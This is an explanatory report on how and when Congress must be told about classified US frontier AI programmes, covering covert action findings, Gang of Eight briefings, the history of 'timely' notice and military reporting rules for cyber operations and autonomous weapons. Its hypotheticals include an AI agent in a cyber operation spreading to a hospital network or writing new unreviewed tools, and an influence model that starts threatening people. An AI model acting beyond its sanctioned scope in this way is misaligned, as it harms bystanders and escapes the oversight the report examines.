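# How and when Congress is told about classified frontier AI programmes

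## What counts as a classified frontier AI programme, and who in Congress can be told?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the newest versions of the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude. A classified frontier AI programme is a secret government effort to build, buy, test or use one of these models. In the United States, the President and the agencies under him run such programmes, and Congress is the main outside check on them. In practice, a limited number of its members provide that check, sometimes only eight or four.

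Congress had spying and military operations in mind when it wrote most of the rules on telling its members about classified programmes. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023), a survey by Congress's nonpartisan research staff, traces these rules to the 1970s, when the press disclosed past intelligence abuses and legislators decided their oversight had been too loose. None of the rules uses "classified frontier AI programme" as a legal category. This report uses the phrase for convenience, to cover some very different things.

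Official names are also changing. Presidential documents from 2026 call the Defense Department the Department of War, and ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* mentions an executive order directing agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in everything except statutory documents.

### Four kinds of programme

The government might train a model itself, run a commercial model on classified networks, test a commercial model in secret before the company releases it, or use AI to build a weapon or a cyber tool.

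As of late 2026, the US government is not publicly known to have trained a frontier model itself. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a 5 June directive on AI in the military and intelligence agencies, does allow agencies to "develop AI technologies internally" where security or mission limits rule out a commercial product. It also calls for a plan for high-security AI computing facilities.

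Two publicly known projects come close to classified training of a new frontier model. The Pentagon reportedly plans to train copies of commercial models on classified data inside a secure data centre, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, but this would adapt a company's model rather than create a new one. The Department of Energy's *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models* describes how Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory, has put frontier models on its Venado supercomputer and works with Nvidia and OpenAI. We would not expect to read about a secret training run, though the chips and power it needs would be hard to hide completely.

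Commercial models on classified networks are much better documented. For a time, Anthropic's Claude was one of the few language models approved for the Defense Department's classified networks. Fortune (2026) attributes this to a 2024 deal with Palantir and Amazon Web Services, which supplied the secure software and the cloud. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for "agentic AI workflows", meaning sequences of tasks that software carries out largely by itself. The office did not say how much of the work would be classified.

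In May 2026 the department announced that it would bring frontier models onto its networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, the tiers for classified material. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that Anthropic, by then in a dispute with the Pentagon, was not on the list of firms. The special versions of ChatGPT and Grok that service members can use are outside the subject of this report because they run at Impact Level 5, which Fortune (2026) describes as the level for sensitive but unclassified information.

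With contracts like these, the public usually knows what the government bought but not how it is used. The terms can also be hard to obtain. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported that it took a freedom-of-information lawsuit to reveal that the Pentagon had wanted "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI's tool, meaning that it would seldom decline a request.

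Testing before release began as a fairly open arrangement and has become less so. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, since renamed CAISSI), an office of the Commerce Department, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Older agreements covered Anthropic and OpenAI, bringing the total to five developers. The Decoder reports that the centre had by then run more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. It also reports that companies hand over versions with weaker safeguards for testing, and that the new agreements allow testing in classified environments. Other agencies take part through a task force. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists its members as coming from Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security,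 the National Institutes of Health and the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic spying agency.

Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), expanded the NSA's role in June. Agencies must set up a classified process for measuring what models can do in cyber operations, and the NSA's director decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

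The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August. It was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers and who has access to it. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the NSA's deputy director would not say in late August which companies were taking part, although the agency wants access to "all" models.

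It is debatable how voluntary this is. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which Conner also wrote, was published by the Center for American Progress, a think tank that opposes the administration on much else. It bases its case on two events of June 2026. The Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, which made them unavailable to the public, and two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. OpenAI's announcement confirms the request but does not show that the company had no choice. Several senators had to write to the administration to ask for information about the framework. This matters more for the question of notice, because it suggests that nobody had given them the information.

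AI-built weapons and cyber tools are the hardest to document. Breaking Defense relays reports that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos, a model with significant cyber abilities, before the public could. The agency's uses for it are not public, and the reports are as consistent with repairing American systems as with breaking into foreign ones. For weapons, the plausible case is a drone that uses a model to help pick its targets. The Pentagon has a standing policy on such systems, Directive 3000.09, and in NSPM-11 the President ordered it updated within 90 days.

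Projects of this sort can also fall outside the thresholds that Congress sets. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) examines the AI provisions of the defence authorisation act for 2026, the yearly law that sets military policy. The act requires a Pentagon team to assess every "major" AI system, but a system is major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year, and anything still in research or testing is exempt. A secret weapon project could easily have fewer than 500 users and still be in research or testing.

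### Congress in the 2026 directives

NSPM-11 replaced the previous administration's memorandum on AI in national security and is now the governing presidential policy on the subject. It never mentions Congress, though it does require some reporting within the executive branch. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, for instance by keeping the power to switch off a system on which the military depends. An agency head may grant an exception for up to a year, but must report it in writing within 30 days to the president's national security adviser and science and technology adviser.

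The President also called for a classified annex within 90 days, and for a policy on AI in national security systems with "implementation and reporting requirements". Those requirements could in principle include reports to legislators. Executive Order 14409 doesn't mention Congress either.

Both directives are subject to "applicable law", so any existing statutory duty to inform Congress still applies. They add no new duty specific to AI, so Congress learns of a secret test or purchase only if a rule written for another purpose covers it.

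### The committees

Two sets of committees do most of this oversight. The intelligence committees are the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, and the defence committees are the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of both chambers. As the Congressional Research Service explains, the split follows the legal authority for an activity. The intelligence committees oversee most intelligence work, which is done under Title 50 of the US Code, while the defence committees oversee the armed forces, which act under Title 10. Both chambers reserve some seats on their intelligence committee for members of the defence committees, so that the two sets have some contact.

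Under this scheme, a model that sorts intercepted messages for the CIA would fall to the intelligence committees, and an autonomous drone to the defence committees. The testing of unreleased models has no obvious committee, because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department and the NSA is both a military and an intelligence agency. When two House members introduced a bill in November 2026 to make NSA review of new models compulsory, it went to the Energy and Commerce Committee as well as the Intelligence Committee, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

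Which committees oversee AI could change soon. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next Speaker of the House, had not ruled out a select panel on AI, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Some incoming committee leaders were reportedly lobbying against the panel to protect their own jurisdiction.

### The Gang of Eight and the Gang of Four

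By statute, the President may notify only the Gang of Eight of a covert action, rather than the full intelligence committees, if he finds this essential in "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests of the United States". The group consists of the Speaker and minority leader of the House, the majority and minority leaders of the Senate, and the chair and ranking member (the senior member from the minority party) of each intelligence committee. Presidents also limit briefings on other very sensitive intelligence matters to this group, although no statute provides for it.

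Each pair of posts has one member from each party, so the group always splits four to four, though the change of majority in January 2027 will alter who sits in it.

The Gang of Four is the same group without the party leaders, which leaves the chairs and ranking members of the intelligence committees. Neither statute nor the committees' own rules provide for this custom, but members have reportedly accepted it when the executive branch fears a leak. The Congressional Research Service cites observers who described older briefings of this type as oral, often cursory, and open to one or two senior staff at most. Such briefings are a poor setting for questioning claims about what a frontier model can do, since few members could do so without expert help.

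The Pentagon's special access programmes, its most tightly held projects, have a restricted list of their own.

### Covert and clandestine

"Covert" and "clandestine" sound alike but lead to different rules. In a covert action, the government tries to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad and intends to hide its own role, though people may see the effects. If an agency used a model to flood a foreign country with anonymous political messages, that would be covert. In a clandestine activity, the government wants to hide the activity itself, such as using a model to search stolen documents on a secure network.

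Covert action carries the strictest notice procedure, which begins with a written determination by the President. Its definition excludes "traditional" military activities and work whose main purpose is to gather intelligence. Training or testing an unreleased model in an American laboratory influences nothing abroad, so it is not covert action, however secret it is. Most of the programmes described above would therefore come under the strictest rules only if someone used the result for a covert operation.

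### Four moments of notice

Congress can hear of a programme at four points, and a member's influence shrinks from one to the next.

| When Congress hears | An existing rule | What a member can still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | None in the Congressional Research Service's survey sets notice here | Whether to go ahead |
| Between decision and start | A covert action, once the President has approved it | Scope, safeguards, delay |
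| Within hours or days after | Use of a cyber weapon, within 48 hours | Whether to continue |
| In periodic reports | Military cyber operations, every quarter | Later budgets and laws |

Prior notice to Congress is the general rule for covert action and significant intelligence activities, but it is unusual for sensitive military activities. The intelligence agencies must report "significant anticipated" activities, though they could do so while their plans are still open. In an emergency, the President may approve a covert action first and put the approval in writing up to 48 hours later.

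For intelligence activities other than covert action, the agency concerned decides what is significant enough to report, and then has 14 days from that decision to send the notice. The 14-day period can therefore start late, and it would never start if the agency saw its new model as ordinary office software.

The weakness of periodic reports is that they are slow, so the models they describe may be out of use by the time Congress receives them. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems, while companies release new frontier models many times a year. A separate report to Congress on advanced AI, from a committee of senior defence officials, is due on 31 January 2027.

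The duty is to keep the committees "fully and currently informed", and nothing in the Congressional Research Service's account gives a committee, or the Gang of Eight, a vote at any of these points on whether an activity goes ahead. The November House bill would give the NSA, not Congress, the power to stop a release. A company could generally release a covered model only after acting on the NSA's recommendations, and the review could last 30 days, with a possible 30 more. Members of Congress who object to what they hear in a secret briefing can question the officials in the room and complain to the President. They can also try to cut the money in a later bill, but they would have to persuade colleagues who may not have the right to know what the money is for.

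## When must the President report a covert action?

The President must report a covert action to both intelligence committees, in writing, after he approves it and before it begins. He can instead tell only the Gang of Eight, or tell nobody in Congress beforehand and inform the committees later, "in a timely fashion". Congress has never defined that phrase in the statute as a number of days, and it has argued with presidents over the meaning since the 1980s.

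Section 3093 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, sets out the procedure. Suppose, for example, that the CIA wants an AI system to run 5,000 social media accounts in a foreign country. The accounts would pose as local citizens and try to turn voters against a planned naval base for one of America's rivals.

The setting is realistic enough. Common Dreams' *The Third Door* (2026), an opinion piece against covert regime change, cites newspaper reports from August that the CIA had set up a Cuba task force with cyber operators and specialists in covert influence. The CIA declined to comment.

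### Is it a covert action?

The 5,000 accounts fit the definition because they would try to influence political conditions abroad while hiding the government's role. The members of both chambers who settled the final text in 1991 explained in their report (Senate Intelligence Committee, 2024) that the definition excludes campaigns the government acknowledges as its own. If the American embassy ran the same AI system under its own name, that would not be covert action, even if the embassy hid what it hoped to achieve.

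The statute's exceptions cover intelligence gathering, administration, the security of the government's own operations, and traditional military, counterintelligence, diplomatic and law enforcement activities. They also cover routine support for military, diplomatic or law enforcement work, or for other agencies' open work abroad.

An activity is exempt from the covert action rules if its primary purpose is to gather intelligence. If the CIA used the accounts mainly to draw foreign officials into private conversations and learn their plans, the looser rules for other intelligence activities would apply, even if the software and fake profiles were identical to those used in a covert action. An agency that used one network for both intelligence gathering and covert action would have to decide which purpose was primary before Congress heard anything.

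### What the President has to sign

To approve the campaign, the President must determine that it is necessary to support "identifiable foreign policy objectives" and important to national security. He records this in a finding, which must name every agency that will fund the action or take a significant part in it. If the CIA relied heavily on the NSA to keep the accounts hidden, for example, the finding would have to name both.

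The finding must also state whether the government expects to use third parties in a significant way. A foreign intelligence service that helped to run the accounts would count as a third party. A company that supplied the model under contract probably would not, because the statute excludes government contractors.

A finding cannot authorise anything that breaks the Constitution or a statute. Congress has separately banned covert action intended to influence politics, public opinion, policies or the media in the United States. Posts written for a foreign audience can easily reach American readers, especially if the two audiences share a language. The ban depends on intent, so accidental spread would not obviously breach it.

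These requirements do not oblige the President to describe the tool used. He could approve "online influence activities" in a finding that doesn't say that an AI model writes the posts or whether a person checks them first. Agencies must provide information about a covert action, including its legal basis, when either committee requests it, but members would need to know enough to request it.

The finding must normally be in writing before the action starts, and the President cannot use one to approve something that has already happened. In an emergency, he has up to 48 hours to produce the written finding, but someone must still make a written record of his decision at the time.

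Under the statute, this 48-hour limit applies only to putting the President's finding in writing. It is easy to misread as a deadline for telling Congress. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure its rivals about powerful AI, presents it that way, and the Congressional Research Service mentions it when describing what happens if there is no time for prior notification. If the President approved the accounts orally at 6 pm on a Friday, he would need a written finding by 6 pm on Sunday, but he would still have to report to the committees before the first post. If the accounts went live on Friday night with no report, he would be relying on the "timely fashion" provision, which has no 48-hour limit.

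Under section 3094, agencies also may not spend any money on a covert action until the President has issued a finding. A President who signed a finding without notifying Congress would still meet this condition.

### Reporting before the action starts

On the ordinary route, all members of both intelligence committees can learn of the finding. The President must report it in writing "as soon as possible" after he approves it and before the action begins. So if he signed on 1 March and the CIA planned to start posting on 1 June, he could not properly wait until 31 May. Each committee's chair also receives a signed copy.

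The statute does not define when an action starts. The influence campaign could start with the first political post, or earlier, when the CIA creates the false profiles and begins building up their followers with harmless chat about football. The committees would have a better chance of changing the plan if the earlier date counted.

The agencies must keep reporting after the finding, because their duty to keep the committees "fully and currently informed" extends to significant failures. If a social media company exposed the network, or the model began to threaten people instead of arguing with them, the CIA would have a significant failure to report. This duty applies only as far as it is consistent with protecting sources, methods and other very sensitive matters. Congress did not attach the same qualification to the President's duty to report the finding.

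The President must also report any significant change to a covert action he has already approved, and any significant new undertaking under an old finding. In deciding whether an undertaking is significant, he has to consider six things:

- a significant risk of loss of life
- an expansion of existing authorities, including those for research and development
- significant spending or other resources
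- a need for notice under the separate funding rules in section 3094
- a significant risk of disclosing intelligence sources or methods
- a foreseeable risk of serious diplomatic damage if the activity leaked

These factors cover some of the ways an AI campaign could grow. Extending it to an allied country would risk serious diplomatic damage, and posts that stirred up a violent crowd could get people killed. The factors fit other changes poorly, such as if the CIA replaced the model with a much more persuasive one or stopped having staff approve posts before they go out. Either change could alter the campaign more than a doubled budget would, yet neither is clearly on the list. The President could still decide that such a change was significant, but the factors give him little reason to.

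A finding has no expiry date either. The *Common Dreams* piece describes section 3093 as having "no clock, no expiry, and no vote". This is right about expiry and votes but slightly overstates the lack of a clock, since the section sets deadlines of 48 hours for the paperwork and 180 days for reviewing restricted access.

### Telling only eight members

A President who invokes "extraordinary circumstances" to report only to the Gang of Eight must give written reasons for the restriction. The President may also include other congressional leaders.

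In 1991 the conferees wrote that this option was for actions of such extraordinary sensitivity or risk to life that as few people as possible should know about them. They expected the executive branch to limit knowledge among its own staff in the same way. It would often be hard to show that an influence campaign met that standard. If hundreds of officials, contractors and engineers knew about the 5,000 accounts, it would be difficult to argue that the other members of the intelligence committees could not be told. But the statute does not include this standard, and the President decides when the option applies.

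The statute appears to require the President to tell the eight members of Congress before the action starts, although its paragraph on restricted notice doesn't repeat the word "before". The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* (2013) treats advance notice as a requirement. The surrounding text supports this reading, because a President who uses neither the full report nor the restricted one must explain why he did not give "prior notice", which implies that both are forms of it.

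The President must tell the remaining committee members that he has given a restricted report and provide them with a general description of the finding that is consistent with his reasons for secrecy. For the influence campaign, this description might be only a sentence about political activity in a certain region. He must also keep a record of which members received the finding and when.

Within 180 days of giving his reasons, the President must either open the finding to every member of both committees or submit a new statement that the restriction is still essential. Under the statute, the new statement goes only to the leaders who already know, although the 2013 survey describes it as going to all committee members. If the President gave his reasons on 1 March, he would have to choose by 28 August. He could then renew the restriction for another 180 days, and there is no limit on renewals.

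Patell and Guest count the Gang of Eight option and this renewal among three exceptions that could each keep Congress uninformed indefinitely. That is somewhat overstated for these two, because eight members would know about the campaign and the others would have an outline. But most of the committee could do little more about the campaign than if they had been told nothing.

### How Congress arrived at this text

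The phrase "timely fashion" comes from the Hughes–Ryan Amendment of 1974. Congress passed it after revelations about covert military operations in Southeast Asia and other intelligence activities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action* (2011). The amendment barred the CIA from spending money on a covert action unless the President found it important to national security and described it to the appropriate committees in a timely fashion. There could be as many as eight such committees, and Congress did not define "timely fashion".

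In 1980, President Carter tried to rescue American hostages in Iran without telling the intelligence committees first. His CIA director, Stansfield Turner, briefed them afterwards. Most members reportedly accepted the need for secrecy, but Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, thought the decision showed distrust. He suggested that future presidents could tell a smaller group, so that at least somebody in Congress would know.

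Congress adopted this idea in the 1980 Act, which created the Gang of Eight option. The Act made prior notice to the intelligence committees the general rule and kept the requirement to report "in a timely fashion" for cases where the President had not given prior notice. At Senator Howard Baker's urging, it also made clear that the committees had no power to approve or reject an operation.

The sponsors expected the eight leaders, not the President, to decide when the full committees should learn of a restricted operation. Senator Walter Huddleston, who managed the bill on the Senate floor, said so during the debate. But Congress did not write this into the text, and the 2013 survey found no sign of procedures for such notification in the committees' rules.

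The next overhaul followed the Iran–Contra affair, in which the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran and used the profits to fund rebels in Nicaragua. Most of the present section dates from the resulting Act of 1991. The Act put into statute for the first time the rules that findings must be in writing, must name the agencies involved and cannot approve past actions. William Conner notes in *Intelligence Oversight*, a monograph on the Act, that it also contained the first statutory definition of covert action and repealed Hughes–Ryan.

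In 2010 Congress revised the rules for Gang of Eight briefings. The House Intelligence Committee wanted the intelligence committees to control who could attend restricted briefings. The administration threatened a veto, and the House eventually accepted the Senate's milder version. That version left the choice with the President but added the 180-day review, the general description for other members, the requirement for written reasons and the six factors for judging new undertakings. A 2014 amendment requires the President to have a written plan for responding if a covert action leaks.

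### How long is "timely"?

In December 1986 Charles Cooper, who headed the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives the executive branch its legal advice, concluded that President Reagan could lawfully have kept the Iran arms sales from Congress for months. The strongest claim for delay still rests on his reasoning in *The President’s Compliance with the “Timely Notification” Requirement of Section 501(b)* (1986).

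Cooper began with the Constitution, which gives the "executive Power" to the President. He took this power to include foreign affairs, except where the Constitution gives Congress a share, and he considered secret negotiations and intelligence operations central to it. He relied heavily on the 1936 Supreme Court case *Curtiss-Wright*, in which the Court called the President the "sole organ" of the federal government in international relations.

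If the Constitution gives the President this power, Congress cannot take it away by statute or by attaching conditions to funding. Cooper therefore argued that vague wording in a reporting law should leave the President as much discretion as the language allows, because this avoids a constitutional conflict. He concluded that the vague word "timely" must mean as soon as the President judges that telling the committees will not interfere with the operation's success, and that this left the President "virtually unfettered discretion" over when to tell them.

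He also argued on practical grounds that a fixed deadline would prevent a President from keeping any operation secret from Congress for longer than the deadline, however delicate it was. Permission to withhold notice before an operation began would be worth little, he argued, if the President had to give notice halfway through.

Cooper's reliance on *Curtiss-Wright* is open to challenge. The President in that case was acting under an act of Congress, so the Court's remarks about him acting alone were arguably not needed for its decision. Cooper acknowledged this criticism and disagreed with it. His practical argument also proves less than he wanted, because it shows only that a delay of a few days is very valuable to a rescue mission that lasts one night.

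The 1980 debates also give Cooper little support. He quoted Huddleston to show that Congress accepted that a President might claim constitutional authority to withhold prior notice. But in the same answer, Huddleston said that the President could not claim "the identical authority" to withhold timely notice. Cooper conceded in a footnote that the point was open to dispute, and that he had written under urgent time pressure without covering both sides fully.

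Both intelligence committees rejected the opinion when they learned of it, and by 1989 Congress was discussing a 48-hour deadline for notice. William Barr, Cooper's successor, drafted a softer reading. According to a White House memorandum, *Response to Senator Cohen on 48 Hour Notification and Covert Action* (Rostow, 1989), Barr's draft interpreted the opinion as allowing the President to delay notice in extraordinary circumstances, such as a risk to human life, until those circumstances ended.

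The Justice Department did not change its position on prior notice. The CIA usually starts a covert action with money from its Reserve for Contingencies, a fund that Congress tops up each year. Congress was considering barring the CIA from using this money for covert action unless the President had told the committees first. In July, the Office of Legal Counsel (1989) advised that this condition would be unconstitutional.

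The two sides reached an understanding that October. The Los Angeles Times' *White House, Senators Said to Agree on Covert Policy* reported, from an unnamed source, that the administration would not commit to giving notice within 48 hours but in most cases would give it beforehand or within a few days. President George H. W. Bush wrote to the committees that he expected to give prior notice in almost every case, and notice "within a few days" in the rare exceptions. If he ever waited longer, he would rely on his constitutional authority.

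This nearly failed a year later, when Bush refused to sign the intelligence bill. In a memorandum explaining his refusal, Bush (1990) objected mainly to a clause that treated a request to a foreign government or private citizen as a covert action in itself. He also complained that Congress, in its report on the bill, had interpreted "timely" as "within a few days" with no exceptions, a reading he called unconstitutional.

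In 1991 Congress dropped the clause on requests and kept "in a timely fashion" in the statute. In their report, the conferees reprinted Bush's letter in full, rejected Cooper's opinion and wrote that the phrase meant notice within a few days. They also admitted that if the Constitution allowed a President to wait longer, their interpretation could not bind him. The Los Angeles Times (1991) called the new language "fuzzier", which seems fair.

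When he signed the Act, Bush (1991) repeated that he intended to follow the letters and said the notice rule had not changed in substance. He also reserved a constitutional authority to withhold information that could seriously harm foreign relations or national security. Robert Gates, his nominee to run the CIA, went further than Bush, saying that notice should wait a few days at most and that he would consider resigning if it took longer.

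"A few days" is therefore the best reading of the statute, since the people who wrote the final text adopted that reading and President Bush, who signed the text, had promised to follow it. The reading is less secure than a deadline in the statute would be, because Bush's letters stated only one President's intentions and the conference report explains the statute but is not part of it.

### Why no court has settled it

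The conferees wrote that only the courts could decide whether the Constitution lets a President withhold notice. No court has done so, because the members of Congress who would have reason to sue don't know it while the action remains secret. Once they find out, the President can inform them in full, which leaves little for a judge to order.

Congress also gave the courts few means of enforcing section 3093, which has no penalty for late notice and no provision for members to sue. In November 1986, the *Washington Post* had already pointed out the lack of a penalty (Kurtz 1986, *Congress Was Warned of Notification Law Leeway*). Judges have also been wary of intervening. Cooper cited a 1948 Supreme Court opinion that warned courts against overturning foreign policy decisions based on secret information that judges do not have.

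### The influence campaign without prior notice

Suppose the President signs a finding for the 5,000 accounts on 1 March, the CIA starts posting that day, and nobody tells Congress. When the committees would hear about it depends on whose reading of the reporting requirement the President follows.

| Reading of "timely" | When the committees would hear |
|---|---|
| The conferees, 1991 | In the first week of March |
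| Bush's letters | In the first week of March, unless the President claims constitutional authority to wait |
| Barr's draft, as Rostow describes it | When any extraordinary circumstances, such as a risk to life, have passed |
| Office of Legal Counsel, 1986 | When disclosure would no longer threaten the campaign, perhaps only after it ends |

Cooper's reading works especially badly for this sort of operation. A hostage rescue soon succeeds or fails, and then there is much less reason for secrecy. Influence accounts are useful only while people believe in them, so disclosure would threaten their success for as long as they ran, and an AI system could keep them running for years.

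When Turner testified on the 1980 bill, he wanted flexibility for operations that involved grave personal danger or needed special speed and secrecy, but he thought Congress should generally hear at the outset about activities with long-term consequences or a long duration. Cooper replied that "generally" did not mean "always", and that Turner had not considered operations that were both long and dangerous. Cooper's answer is reasonable for a secret negotiation over hostages, but much weaker for an influence campaign that takes weeks to prepare and puts nobody in immediate danger.

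A President who gives no prior notice would also lose the option of telling only eight members. The statute would require him to "fully inform" the intelligence committees and explain why he gave no prior notice, and the 2013 survey reads this as meaning the full committees. The Congressional Research Service's 2023 survey attaches the same duty to Gang of Eight notices, but the statute applies it only when the President has used neither form of prior notice. A President worried mainly about leaks therefore has a reason to brief the eight leaders in advance. He could then keep the details from the other members for 180 days at a time, whereas late notice would have to go to the full committees.

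## How soon must the military report an operation or an autonomous weapon?

The military usually has 48 hours after a sensitive operation to tell Congress about it. When it waives its own rules for an autonomous weapon, it has 30 days. By contrast, the President must normally report a covert action before it begins. Nearly all the military's reports go to the defence committees, unlike reports of covert action.

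Five of the duties below are in the official August 2025 edition of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, published a few months before the defence authorisation act for 2026. The oldest duty is in the War Powers Resolution of 1973, through which Congress tried to stop presidents from taking the country into a conflict without congressional approval. The last three duties concern Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons.

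| Duty | Trigger | Clock | Recipient | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive military operations (section 130f) | A strike or capture aimed at specific people, an operation in defence of US or partner forces, or a rescue | 48 hours after the operation | Defence committees | Written notice, contents not specified |
| Sensitive military cyber operations (section 395) | A cyber operation that meets tests of target and risk | 48 hours after the operation | Defence committees | Written notice, contents not specified |
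| Cyber weapons (section 396) | Use of a cyber tool that a military department has approved as a weapon | 48 hours after use | Defence committees | Written notice, contents not specified |
| Cyber briefings (section 484) | All offensive and significant defensive cyber operations | Every quarter, covering the previous one | Defence committees | Operations by command, legal authorities, readiness |
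| Sensitive activity briefings (section 485) | Counterterrorism, irregular warfare and other sensitive activities | Every quarter | Defence committees | Activity by region, legal issues, work with other agencies |
| War Powers Resolution | Sending forces into hostilities, or into a foreign country equipped for combat | Report within 48 hours; hostilities end after 60 days unless Congress approves | Speaker of the House and president pro tempore of the Senate | Reasons, legal authority, expected scope and length |
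| Changes to Directive 3000.09 (2024 Act) | Any change to the directive | 30 days after the change | Defence committees | Briefing on the change and the reasons for it |
| Autonomous weapons in use (2025 Act) | Approval or deployment of a lethal autonomous weapon | Yearly, to the end of 2029 | Defence committees | Report, including weapons with a waiver |
| Waivers of Directive 3000.09 (section 1061, 2026 Act) | A waiver | 30 days after the waiver | Defence committees | Reasons, description of the weapon, expected duration |

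The three 48-hour sections in Title 10 don't list what a notice must contain, so the Secretary of Defense could name the AI system involved or leave it out. Each section requires advance notice only when the Secretary changes his reporting procedures, and he must tell the committees at least 14 days before the change.

### Strikes, rescues and self-defence

Congress first required notice of sensitive military operations in 2013, but asked only that the notice be prompt. It added the 48-hour limit in 2016 and has since extended the requirement to more operations. The original rule covered operations to kill or capture people outside theatres of major hostilities. A later version exempted Afghanistan, Syria and Iraq, and Congress removed that exemption in 2021. U.S. Code section 130f now has no geographical limit.

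Its main limit on which attacks count is that they must target a "specific individual or individuals". If an autonomous drone searched a city for one militant leader and struck him, the strike would clearly count. If the same drone searched a valley for any rocket launcher and destroyed the first it found, nobody would have targeted a specific person, and the Secretary would not have to give notice under this section unless the strike was an act of defence or part of a rescue. Weapons that pick their own targets are likely to work from categories like "rocket launcher", so the rule is poorly suited to them.

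The military must separately notify the committees within 48 hours of designating a foreign partner force that American troops may defend. The committees might therefore learn before any shooting begins that American forces could soon be fighting for a particular militia, though they would learn nothing about the weapons.

### Does Congress hear of cyber operations only once a quarter?

Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, argue that it does, at least for operations under military authority. They point out that the Pentagon must report a strike on one named person within two days, but can cover a whole quarter of offensive and clandestine cyber activity in a single briefing. They conclude that a briefing on a whole quarter, rather than on each operation, cannot reveal the decision to use any particular autonomous system.

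U.S. Code section 395, which Congress added in 2017, requires written notice of individual cyber operations within 48 hours, and section 396 sets the same deadline for the use of a cyber weapon. Malik and colleagues rely on sections 130f, 394 and 484 and discuss neither of these, so their description of the law is wrong. Section 394, the general authority for military cyber operations, refers to section 395 by number and leaves its reporting duty intact.

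The quarterly briefing is also more detailed than the word "aggregate" suggests. Under U.S. Code section 484, the Pentagon must describe the operations separately for each military command. It must also cover any presidential directives and delegations of authority since the last briefing, so the committees could learn that the President had given commanders more freedom to use AI agents. The military may, however, aggregate the results of its legal reviews of cyber weapons, which it reports each quarter under section 396.

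Malik and colleagues' argument does hold for operations that fall outside both 48-hour rules. The committees may hear of these only in the quarterly briefing, for which section 484 sets no date. If Cyber Command, the military's headquarters for cyber operations, carried out such an operation on 2 January, the committees might hear of it in April or as late as June. Malik and colleagues are also right that nobody has to send Congress a record of each authorisation. Their proposed 72-hour notice would run from the authorisation, whereas the period in section 395 starts only after the operation.

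### Which AI-run cyber operations fall below the threshold?

A cyber operation is "sensitive" under section 395 only if it passes three tests. The armed forces must carry it out. They must intend a cyber effect on a foreign terrorist organisation or a country, including that country's forces and proxies elsewhere, and the United States must not be in publicly acknowledged hostilities with the target. Finally, the operation must have a medium or high rating on at least one of these measures:

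- collateral effects, either in the estimate or in the result
- intelligence gained or lost
- the probability of political retaliation
- the probability of detection, if the military wants to avoid it

The Secretary can also treat an operation as sensitive even when every rating is low. Defensive operations count as well as offensive ones. Exercises that all the affected countries consent to are exempt, and so are covert actions, which have their own rules.

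None of the tests depends on how much a person supervised the operation. For example, Cyber Command might tell an AI agent to find and wipe the servers where a foreign army keeps stolen American documents. The planners might expect no damage to anyone else, little effect on intelligence, no retaliation and a small chance of detection. If the ratings are all low, the Secretary doesn't have to report the operation under section 395, even if the agent chose every server and no officer checked its choices.

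This is more worrying because the ratings can be unreliable. Planners make several of them in advance, and an agent's behaviour can be harder to predict than an ordinary program's. The test does cover some unexpected results. If the agent spread to a hospital's network, the operation could become sensitive, but only after somebody discovered the damage and rated it as medium or high.

The rule also doesn't cover some operations, however risky they are. It excludes attacks on a country the United States is openly fighting, and on a criminal gang that has no link to a state and is not on the terrorist list. An agent that only copied files would probably have no "cyber effect" in the relevant sense.

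Preparation for later attacks is harder to classify. Ali (2019), in *The Bloody Nose*, argued that section 395 would not change the oversight of certain cyber operations that the military carries out to prepare for a conventional attack. Congress rewrote the definition in 2021, after Ali wrote, but the problem may remain. An agent hidden in a foreign power grid, ready to switch it off in a future war, has no effect on the grid yet, although the military intends one later. The statute doesn't settle whether that intention is enough, but such preparation should at least appear in the quarterly briefing, because section 394 expressly includes it.

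Section 396 closes part of the gap. It applies in open war as well as in peacetime and has no risk threshold, so the military must give notice within 48 hours of using an approved cyber weapon on a wartime enemy. Because the rule covers only approved weapons, it could miss some attacks by AI agents. If a military department had approved the whole agent as a weapon, each attack with it would require notice. But if the department had approved only certain tools and the agent wrote a new one during an operation, using that tool would not trigger this notice, because nobody would have reviewed it.

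### The War Powers Resolution

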